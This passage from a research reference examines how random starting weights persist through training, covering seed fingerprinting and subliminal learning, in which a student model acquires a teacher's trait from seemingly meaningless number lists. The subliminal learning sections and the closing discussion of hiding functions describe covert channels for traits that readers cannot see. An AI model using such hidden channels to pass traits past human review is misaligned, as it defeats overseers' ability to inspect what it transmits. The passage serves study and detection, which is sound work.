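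The coefficient is also a poor measure of the starting weights' influence, because the updates themselves depend on where training started. In the earlier toy loss, (w² − 1)², c is 1 because there is no weight decay, yet runs from 0.1 and 0.2 end at the same weight. If a little weight decay shrank c to nearly 0, the final weight would still have the same sign as the starting weight, because the updates would have pushed it in that direction throughout.

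Bordt and colleagues compared the coefficient with the actual influence of training data. They showed the 124-million-parameter model some benchmark questions 144 times each, then continued training on other text with four different settings of weight decay. The model's advantage on those questions always disappeared faster than weight decay shrank the updates from them. The advantage took about 120 steps to disappear with the strongest decay and tens of thousands with the weakest. It faded even without weight decay, because later updates overwrote the earlier ones.

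This suggests that c_t overstates how much a network retains from individual questions, but it may not overstate how much the network retains of its starting weights. A benchmark question affects a few updates, while the starting weights affect every update from the first step and influence which neurons come to respond to which features. Nothing in later training pushes the network to switch to another arrangement that would work equally well.

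### Changing the scale of the start

To test whether the starting weights influence the trained network, an experiment has to change them and see whether the trained network changes. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) did this for the scale of the weights in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*. They trained 6,250 copies of ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of 25 starting scales, five optimizers, five batch sizes and ten seeds. The largest scale was 25 times the smallest. The optimizers were plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each gradient from a small batch of examples, SGD with momentum, Adam, AdamW and Muon. Every run started with a learning rate of 0.001, which is low for SGD, and lasted 300 epochs, or passes through the data.

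With plain SGD and batches of 128 images, the networks fitted at least 99.5% of the training images on average at every starting scale. But their test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, a spread of 26.5 percentage points before rounding. The spread was 4.3 points for Adam, 4.7 for AdamW and 4.0 for Muon.

Too little training does not explain the spread among the SGD networks. Das and colleagues extended training to 5,000 epochs, and the spread hardly changed. With batches of 16, it fell from 22.8 points after 300 epochs to 21.9. This control used only five scales and one seed, but the spread is much larger than the usual difference between seeds.

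Larger learning rates and weight penalties did remove the effect. The table below covers batches of 128. The coefficients were again calculated for this report, and they assume that the penalty shrinks the weights by ηλ per step, as Das and colleagues do in their theory. They cover the whole training run, whereas the accuracies come from the point in training with the lowest validation loss.

| Optimizer | Starting learning rate | Weight decay or penalty | Starting weights remaining (c) | Spread in test accuracy (points) |
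|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.001 | none | 100% | 26.5 |
| SGD | 0.001 | 0.01 | 62% | 18.5 |
| SGD | 0.01 | none | 100% | 23.8 |
| SGD | 0.01 | 0.001 | 62% | 17.4 |
| SGD | 0.01 | 0.005 | 9% | 0.9 |
| SGD | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.9% | 0.3 |
| SGD | 0.1 | none | 100% | 8.1 |
| Adam | 0.001 | none | 100% | 4.3 |
| AdamW | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 99.5% | 4.7 |

For SGD at the two lower learning rates, the coefficient predicts the spread fairly well. Two quite different combinations of learning rate and penalty both leave 62% of the starting weights, and their spreads are almost the same. But Adam has a coefficient of 100% and a small spread. In these experiments, then, results depended little on the starting scale when the coefficient was small, but could depend on it either a little or a lot when the coefficient was large.

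A standard recipe for training such networks removed the dependence entirely. It uses SGD with momentum, a learning rate of 0.1, a penalty of 0.0005 and randomly shifted and flipped images. Networks from the smallest and largest starting scales both reached 94.2%, the best result in the study at this batch size. Momentum multiplies the effect of each gradient by about ten, so the initialization coefficient for this recipe is below one millionth.

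### Three clocks for forgetting

Das and colleagues argue that the number of epochs is the wrong measure of how long a network has had to forget its start. They propose three running totals instead, each for a different mechanism:

- for the noise and finite step size of SGD, the sum of η² over all steps, divided by the batch size;
- for weight decay, λ times the sum of η;
- for optimizers such as Adam, the sum of η.

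The second total equals −ln c, so the initialization coefficient is one of the clocks in another form. The first total explains why longer training had so little effect. With a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128, it reaches only about 0.0007 after 300 epochs and 0.012 after 5,000. With a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 16, it reaches about 4.7 after 300 epochs, and the spread fell to 9.7 points.

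Part of the starting weights can survive training even in a network with just two weights, a and b, whose output is their product. Under gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the imbalance a² − b² never changes. If the target output is 1, a start at a = 0.1 and b = 0 therefore ends with both weights close to 1, while a start at a = 3 and b = 0 ends at about a = 3.02 and b = 0.33. Both networks give the right output, but their weights keep the starting imbalance however long training continues. Weight decay shrinks the imbalance exponentially. Each finite step changes it by an amount proportional to η², where η is the learning rate. With Adam's rescaling, the change is proportional to η, which is much larger when η is small.

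Das and colleagues proved these statements for simple linear networks. For ResNets, they offer the clocks only as a way to organize the results. When they plotted sensitivity to the starting scale against the clocks, the curves for different batch sizes approximately lined up.

Normalization probably explains part of the difference between SGD and Adam. When a normalization layer cancels the scale of a weight matrix, multiplying the weights by 25 divides their gradients by 25. An SGD step is then 25 times smaller on weights 25 times larger, so its relative effect falls by a factor of 625. Adam rescales the gradient, so the relative effect of its steps falls by a factor of only 25. For AdamW, Wang and Aitchison prove that if no weight's scale affects the network's output and the schedule for learning rate times weight decay is fixed, the starting scale affects training only through its ratio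 to the initial learning rate.

The poor results from large starting scales look like lazy training because the weights move little relative to their size. Das and colleagues did not test whether these networks keep their initial features, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

The experiment varies the scale of the random starting weights. At any one scale, the ten SGD networks with batches of 128 had different starting weights and saw the images in a different order, but the standard deviation of their accuracies was less than one point. The particular random numbers hardly affected accuracy, even when their scale affected it a great deal. But equally accurate networks can compute different functions, so none of these results shows that training erased the influence of the seed.

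### Random-looking weights from gradient noise

As weight decay removes the starting weights, training updates replace them, and these updates are also partly random. Each update is computed from a small batch of examples, so it differs by chance from the update the full dataset would give. Wang and Aitchison describe the weights from AdamW as a moving average of these noisy updates. In the 500,000-step example, the average covers roughly the last 1/(ηλ) steps, or about 60,000.

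A rough calculation gives the size of the accumulated noise. Suppose the gradient for some weight is pure noise. Adam rescales it to a typical size of 1, so each step moves the weight by about η in a random direction and adds η² to its variance. Weight decay removes a fraction 2ηλ of the variance at each step. The two effects balance when

variance = η / (2λ).

With η = 0.000165 and λ = 0.1, the noise from the batches has a standard deviation of about 0.029, slightly larger than the 0.02 that GPT-2's weights start with. By the end of the run, this noise could have completely replaced the starting noise, while each starting weight contributes only about 0.000005.

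Structure accumulates more efficiently than noise. If a weight's rescaled gradient has a small consistent part of average size s, that part builds up to s/λ. With s = 0.003, this is 0.03, about the same size as the noise. A consistent part that is only 0.3% of the typical gradient, too small to detect in any single step, can therefore account for half of the variance between weights at the end of training.

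Real training differs from this calculation, partly because the learning rate changes and larger batches make the gradients less noisy. Bergsma and colleagues argue that a language model first moves away from its starting weights, then enters a longer phase in which gradient noise is the main obstacle. Lowering the learning rate towards zero helps in the second phase because the final weights then average over more updates. They base this on how well models predict text under different learning rate schedules and batch sizes, and did not measure the noise in the weights directly.

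Gradient noise could produce much of the random-looking bulk in a language model's spectrum, but this noise is unlikely to be as featureless as the starting noise. Each gradient is a sum of outer products involving the layer's inputs, and its noise is stronger in directions where those inputs vary more. Adam rescales each weight's update separately, which changes this pattern but does not necessarily remove it.

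An analyst can't subtract gradient noise the way they can subtract cW0, because each gradient depends on the current weights, which depend on all the earlier gradients. The only general way to regenerate the noise is to repeat the training run with the same data and closely matching software and hardware. This is true even when one seed sets both the starting weights and the order of the training examples, as in the experiments by Das and colleagues.

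Developers sometimes average the weights from several points late in training, which can remove some of the noise without a rerun. Bergsma and colleagues describe this as an alternative to lowering the learning rate, though typically a less effective one. In the 500,000-step example, weights saved 1,000 steps apart would share nearly all their noise, because the noise persists for about 60,000 steps. Weights saved much farther apart would have more independent noise, but the network might also have learned something new in between.

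Hidden structure is also more plausible in gradient noise than in the initialization. The starting weights contain no information about the data, but the random part of an update depends on which examples are in the batch, so it can contain information about them. If one unusual document pushed the weights in a direction that no other document did, an analyst would see the push as noise, but it could still affect how the model responds to similar text. ARC's conjecture about explanations learned alongside a network allows for this because its seed includes the random choice of training data.

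## Traces of the seed in trained language models

Researchers can sometimes tell which random weights a trained language model started from, even after a long training run, when weight decay may have shrunk the direct copy of each starting weight to almost nothing. One clue is how the model responds to meaningless input.

### Token preferences before training

A transformer can favour certain next tokens before any training, and the random seed affects which ones. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed 10,000 sequences of random tokens to untrained models and recorded which next token each model ranked highest. A GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion parameters, initialized with seed 43, ranked the same token, out of about 50,000, highest for 10.2% of the longest sequences. With seed 42, a different token came first most often, 6.35% of the time. Both models had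 the same token vectors, so the difference came from the layers between input and output. The effect was far weaker in a small LLaMA-style model, where no token reached 0.1%.

The preference comes from nonlinearities that treat positive and negative numbers differently, such as ReLU. Suppose two unrelated random inputs pass through a random layer. Each neuron receives a number that is equally likely to be positive or negative, with standard deviation σ. After ReLU, its output averages 0.399σ and its average square is σ²/2. Both inputs therefore produce activity with the same positive average in every neuron. The cosine similarity of the two activity vectors, which is 0 for perpendicular vectors and 1 for parallel ones, is about

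0.399² / 0.5 = 1/π ≈ 0.32.

The next random matrix turns this shared part into a direction that depends on the seed but hardly at all on the input.

Attention strengthens the effect. In an untrained transformer, it roughly averages the vectors of all T tokens so far, which preserves the part they share and mostly cancels the parts that differ. In a simplified model, Li and colleagues proved that the similarity between two sequences rises to T/(T + π − 1), which is 0.98 for 128 tokens.

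Finally, the model scores each token by how well its vector lines up with the last internal vector. The token closest to the shared direction scores highest on many inputs. In about 76% of 100 random models, this was the token the model predicted most often. With tanh, which treats positive and negative numbers symmetrically, the expected similarity is zero.

### Testing for a shared seed

Training has to override these preferences, since a model that kept predicting one token would be useless. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SeedPrints*, looked for what remains. Their method, which Li and colleagues also use with small changes, tests whether two models share a start:

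1. Feed both models the same random inputs.
2. Average each entry of the model's final internal vector over all inputs, and list the entries with the most extreme averages. Keep the entries that are on both models' lists.
3. For each of these entries, measure how similarly the two models rank the inputs. The measure is Kendall's correlation, the share of input pairs that both models put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.
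4. Check whether these correlations are higher than those from two tables of independent random numbers.

The test reports a shared start if the p-value, the probability of such high correlations between unrelated models, is below 0.01.

The trace is very faint. In one model, the average rank correlation between the trained and untrained versions settled at about 0.006. If this is Kendall's correlation, the two versions ordered 50.3% of input pairs the same way. With 10,000 inputs, chance alone typically shifts a single correlation by about 0.007, so the match can't be detected from one entry. But if the test averages 50 independent entries, the typical chance shift falls to about 0.001, and 0.006 is easy to detect.

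The main experiment used four small LLaMA-style models that differed only in their starting weights. Each trained on the same text of about 10 billion tokens, in the same order. All four matched their own starting weights, with p-values below 0.003. In four comparisons with a different model's starting weights, the lowest p-value was 0.035, so the test made no errors. Eight comparisons are too few to establish an error rate, though, because a test that was wrong 10% of the time would still have a 43% chance of getting all eight right.

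Tong and colleagues also report nearly perfect results on LeafBench, a benchmark with 696 pairs of models. Each related pair consists of a trained model and a modified version of it, such as a fine-tuned or compressed one, so the two share far more than random starting weights. In the conference version of *SeedPrints*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn that detection is considerably easier after fine-tuning.

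The same caution applies to the longest training run in these experiments, which turned Llama 2 into CodeLlama with another 500 billion tokens. The test still linked the two models (p = 0.002), but it compared CodeLlama with the trained Llama 2, not with Llama 2's random starting weights. The direct evidence that a trace of the random start survives training therefore extends to about 10 billion tokens, far fewer than large language models train on.

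### Comparing two sets of weights

Someone who has the weights of both models can use them directly to test whether the models started independently, and Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied such tests. One such test can use the order of the neurons. If two networks started independently, neuron 17 in one has no special relationship to neuron 17 in the other, even if both learned the same features from the same data. Reordering the neurons of one network, along with their connections, gives a network that training was equally likely to produce.

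A tester can measure how similar the matching neurons of two networks are, then repeat the measurement after each of 999 random reorderings of one network's neurons. If the original order gives the highest similarity of all 1,000, the p-value is 1/1,000, whatever data the networks trained on. Someone trying to hide a copied model could defeat this simple version of the test by reordering its neurons, so the tester would first have to match them up again.

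Some weights in a trained language model keep their random initial values, except for scale. The table of token vectors often has a few extra rows that correspond to no token and only pad the table to a convenient size. Like the black-pixel weights described at the beginning, these rows receive no gradient from the data. Weight decay shrinks them but doesn't change their direction.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used these padding rows to find a mistake in PolyPythia, a published collection of Pythia models trained with different seeds to study the effects of randomness. Three of the models were supposed to have the same data order as the original Pythia-160M but different starting weights. Their weights looked independent in the step-0 checkpoints, but by step 1 exact copies of the original model's weights had replaced them. The padding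 rows in the final models pointed in almost exactly the same directions as those at step 1, with cosine similarities above 0.999999997. All three models had therefore trained from the same start, and Tang and colleagues had to train new ones.

### The seed's effect on generated text

A person who sees only a model's output has much less information. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) tested whether a classifier could tell which of several models had written a text. They trained three billion-parameter models from different starting weights on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. Each model then continued up to a million snippets from web pages, and the researchers trained classifiers on the continuations.

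A classifier that only counted words and word pieces identified the right model 38.0% of the time, and one based on a pretrained transformer did so 39.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. When the data order also differed, accuracy rose to 44.5% and 46.1%. The transformer classifier reached 85.0% on six public models from different developers, where guessing would give 16.7%.

The estimated initialization coefficient was about 50%, based on a peak learning rate of 0.0005 and a weight decay of 0.1 over 25,000 steps. The models' texts were hard to tell apart even though about half of every starting weight remained. Suzuki and colleagues also trained models on a trillion tokens, and the effect of the initialization weakened as training continued. If they kept the same learning rates and weight decay, less than 1% of the starting weights remained at the end.

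These results may overstate the influence of the starting weights. Two runs from the same seed can also diverge because of tiny rounding differences between computers, and the study did not include repeated same-seed runs for comparison. Some of the difference between the models could therefore come from training amplifying any small disturbance, rather than from the starting weights in particular.

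Training data leaves a stronger mark on a model's output. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, gave 250 fixed prompts to 32 models and compared each model's 20 most likely next tokens. They then subtracted the overlap expected even between mismatched prompts. The remaining overlap was 0.35 between Pythia models of different sizes, which trained on the same data but can't share starting weights. It was 0.33 between models and their fine-tuned descendants, and 0.17 between models with no documented relationship. The first two figures each come from only three pairs, but they suggest that similar output is weak evidence of shared starting weights.

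### Subliminal learning

Starting weights may also affect what a model learns from another model's output. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a student model acquires a trait from a teacher model through data that seems unrelated to the trait. In a typical experiment, researchers instruct or fine-tune the teacher to favour owls, then have it write lists of numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune the student on the rest. Afterwards, the student names owls as its favourite animal more often.

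Cloud and colleagues explained this with an argument that depends on a shared start. Suppose teacher and student begin with the same weights, and acquiring the trait changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On some unrelated input, the teacher's output then changes by about J·Δ, where J is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The student takes one gradient step towards the teacher's new output. With squared loss and learning rate η, the student's weights change by

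Δ_S = η (J·Δ) J.

The overlap between the two changes is

Δ_S·Δ = η (J·Δ)²,

which is never negative. The student therefore moves at least slightly in the teacher's direction whenever the teacher's change affects the output on that input. If Δ was a gradient step that lowered the loss for the trait, a small enough step by the student lowers that loss too, even though the input had nothing to do with the trait.

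For example, suppose acquiring the trait changes two of the teacher's weights by 0.3 and −0.1, and the gradient on an unrelated input is (1, 2). The teacher's output rises by 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the student's weights change by 0.01 and 0.02. The second weight moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's, but the overlap between the two changes is still positive, at 0.003 − 0.002 = 0.001. A student with different starting weights might have the gradient (−2, 1) on the same input. To raise its output, it would change its weights by −0.02 and 0.01, and the overlap would be −0.007.

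The guarantee covers one small step in which the student trains on the teacher's numerical output. In the experiments with lists of numbers, the student trains for many steps, and only on the tokens the teacher sampled. The argument makes subliminal learning plausible there but does not predict how strong it will be.

Cloud and colleagues also tested the idea on small networks that classify MNIST digits. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that this experiment showed a student can learn from a teacher's outputs even if they have no meaningful connection to what it learns, provided both networks start with the same weights. In language models, Cloud and colleagues found no transfer when teacher and student had different base models, according to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026).

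In the MNIST experiment the shared start was a set of random weights, but in the language models it was a fully trained base model. The argument applies to both because it assumes only that the teacher and student have equal weights before the teacher changes. Two different base models usually differ in training data and architecture as well as seed, so the failures between base models don't show that the random starting weights were the cause.

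### Is the shared start a key?

Subliminal learning resembles encryption in some ways. The lists of numbers affect a student that has the shared weights, which act like a key, but mean nothing to a person reading them. If only an exact match worked, subliminal learning would be a natural example of random numbers concealing information.

Tang and colleagues tested how exact the match has to be. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer a particular animal, had them write lists of numbers and trained students on 10,000 lists each. Each student had its own control, trained on lists from a model without the preference. They counted a run as successful if the student gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control did. The table shows how often runs succeeded and the median increase in that probability among the successful runs.

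| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: same start, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: different start, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: same start, different training text | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo: different start, same training text | 48% | 3.4 |
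| OLMo: both different | 37% | 2.5 |

The number of successes was far above chance in every row. The trait even passed between Pythia and OLMo models, which have different architectures, so a shared start is not necessary. It clearly helped in Pythia but gave no advantage in OLMo. In both families, the largest drop came from switching from the teacher's own base model to any other model.

Another comparison suggests that sharing a seed is not enough for strong transfer. Tang and colleagues retrained Pythia-160M from its original seed, with the original data order and the same version of the training software. The main difference was that they used eight graphics processors instead of 32, which changes how the gradients are added and rounded. Transfer between the original and the rerun was only about as strong as between models with the same start and different data orders, and much weaker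 than with the same trained weights.

Transfer depends even less on shared starting weights when the student receives more information. In a second set of experiments, the student wrote ordinary text, and the teacher supplied its probabilities for every possible next token. The preference passed between models in all the Pythia conditions, and transfer was not consistently stronger when teacher and student had the same base model. Much of the signal was in the probabilities of the animal words. When the researchers restricted the training to the teacher's ten most likely tokens and excluded animal names, transfer within the same model fell sharply but did not disappear. Transfer almost disappeared from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M, which can't have the same starting weights because they differ in size.

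### Why Pythia and OLMo might differ

One possible explanation is that Pythia's training preserved more of the starting weights, so two Pythia models with the same start remained more alike. This conjecture would require the initialization coefficient to be high for Pythia and much lower for OLMo. As calculated earlier, Pythia's coefficient could be high or close to zero, depending on the weight decay. It could be checked using the padding rows, which shrink by that factor during training if weight decay applies to the token vectors as it does to the other matrices.

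The coefficient might not explain much. The Pythia rerun had the same starting weights as the original and nearly the same coefficient, yet most of the transfer disappeared. The tests also differed between the two families. The Pythia models with a shared start were trained on the same text in a different order, while the OLMo models were trained on different text, which could easily have moved their weights further apart. The OLMo models are also about six times larger.

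The signal in the numbers also differed between Pythia and OLMo. Tang and colleagues recorded how often each number came first in a biased teacher's lists, then replaced all the numbers in an unbiased model's lists with random draws at those frequencies. This removed any pattern that depended on the prompt or on earlier numbers. The new lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in four OLMo models. Pythia also depended more on a shared start than OLMo did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if simple number frequencies affected many models in similar ways.

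### Random connections in the teacher

Hadley and Gultepe suggest treating the teacher as if it were nearly a random network. On this view, an instruction to love owls changes the numbers the teacher writes through accidental connections between owls and numbers. In a student with the same connections, the changed numbers are also linked to owls, while in another model they would be linked to something else or to nothing. This would also explain why, in some models, shuffling the numbers destroys the signal.

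Hadley and Gultepe tested whether noise in the weights can carry a trait from a teacher model to its student. They added the same random noise to the teacher's and student's weights, using two trained models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. If meaningful associations, such as cats having nine lives, carried the trait, the noise should have weakened the transfer. Instead, the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. Hadley and Gultepe acknowledge that this doesn't prove that noise is the only carrier in an ordinary model.

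The experiment also doesn't show that the accidental connections come from the original starting weights. The researchers added new noise to trained models, and training itself can create accidental connections, for example by packing many features into a limited number of dimensions. Results from different stages of Pythia's training suggest that leftover initialization isn't the main source. Tang and colleagues repeated the experiment with lists of numbers at 15 points during pretraining, each time using the same saved model for teacher and student. Transfer was weak early on and increased sharply later, whereas weight decay only shrinks the copy of the starting weights as training continues. The early teachers strongly preferred their animal after fine-tuning, so transfer wasn't weak because they had failed to learn the trait.

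Other explanations focus on the data. Schrodi and colleagues found that most of the signal comes from a few "divergence tokens", the points in a list where teachers with different traits would have chosen different numbers. Removing those tokens from the training signal mostly prevents the transfer. Zur and colleagues proposed that some numbers are entangled with particular words, so that making "owl" more likely also makes "087" more likely. Schrodi and colleagues later showed that transfer can happen without this entanglement. This finding about divergence tokens is compatible with the gradient argument, since they are the places where the teacher's change affects its output.

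People who read the lists of numbers can't see the trait in them, but comparing the student's weights with the base model's can reveal it. Amjith and colleagues subtracted the base model's weights from those of students trained only on numbers, and checked which words the difference made more likely. This is the subtraction method from the start of this reference, with a trained base model in place of the random starting weights. They tested 35 traits, including animals, colours and art styles, and could identify the trait of nearly every student.

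### Identifying a seed and hiding a function

A fingerprint can be detectable without being important to what the model does. If the responses follow a bell curve, a Kendall correlation of 0.006 means the untrained model's response predicts about 0.01% of the variation in the trained model's response. The test detects this effect because it can combine measurements from thousands of inputs.

The test also requires a candidate seed. To identify an unknown 32-bit seed, an investigator would have to generate about 4.3 billion untrained models and compare each with the trained one. At the 0.01 threshold, about 43 million wrong seeds would match by chance. Even at the lowest p-value in the four-seed experiment, 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, one or two wrong seeds would probably match as well as the right one.

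To conceal anything, the random numbers would have to stop an analyst from working out what the network computes. A fingerprint is not evidence for or against this. A programmer can put their name in an obfuscated program or a readable one, so a reader who finds the name learns who wrote the program but not how hard it is to understand.
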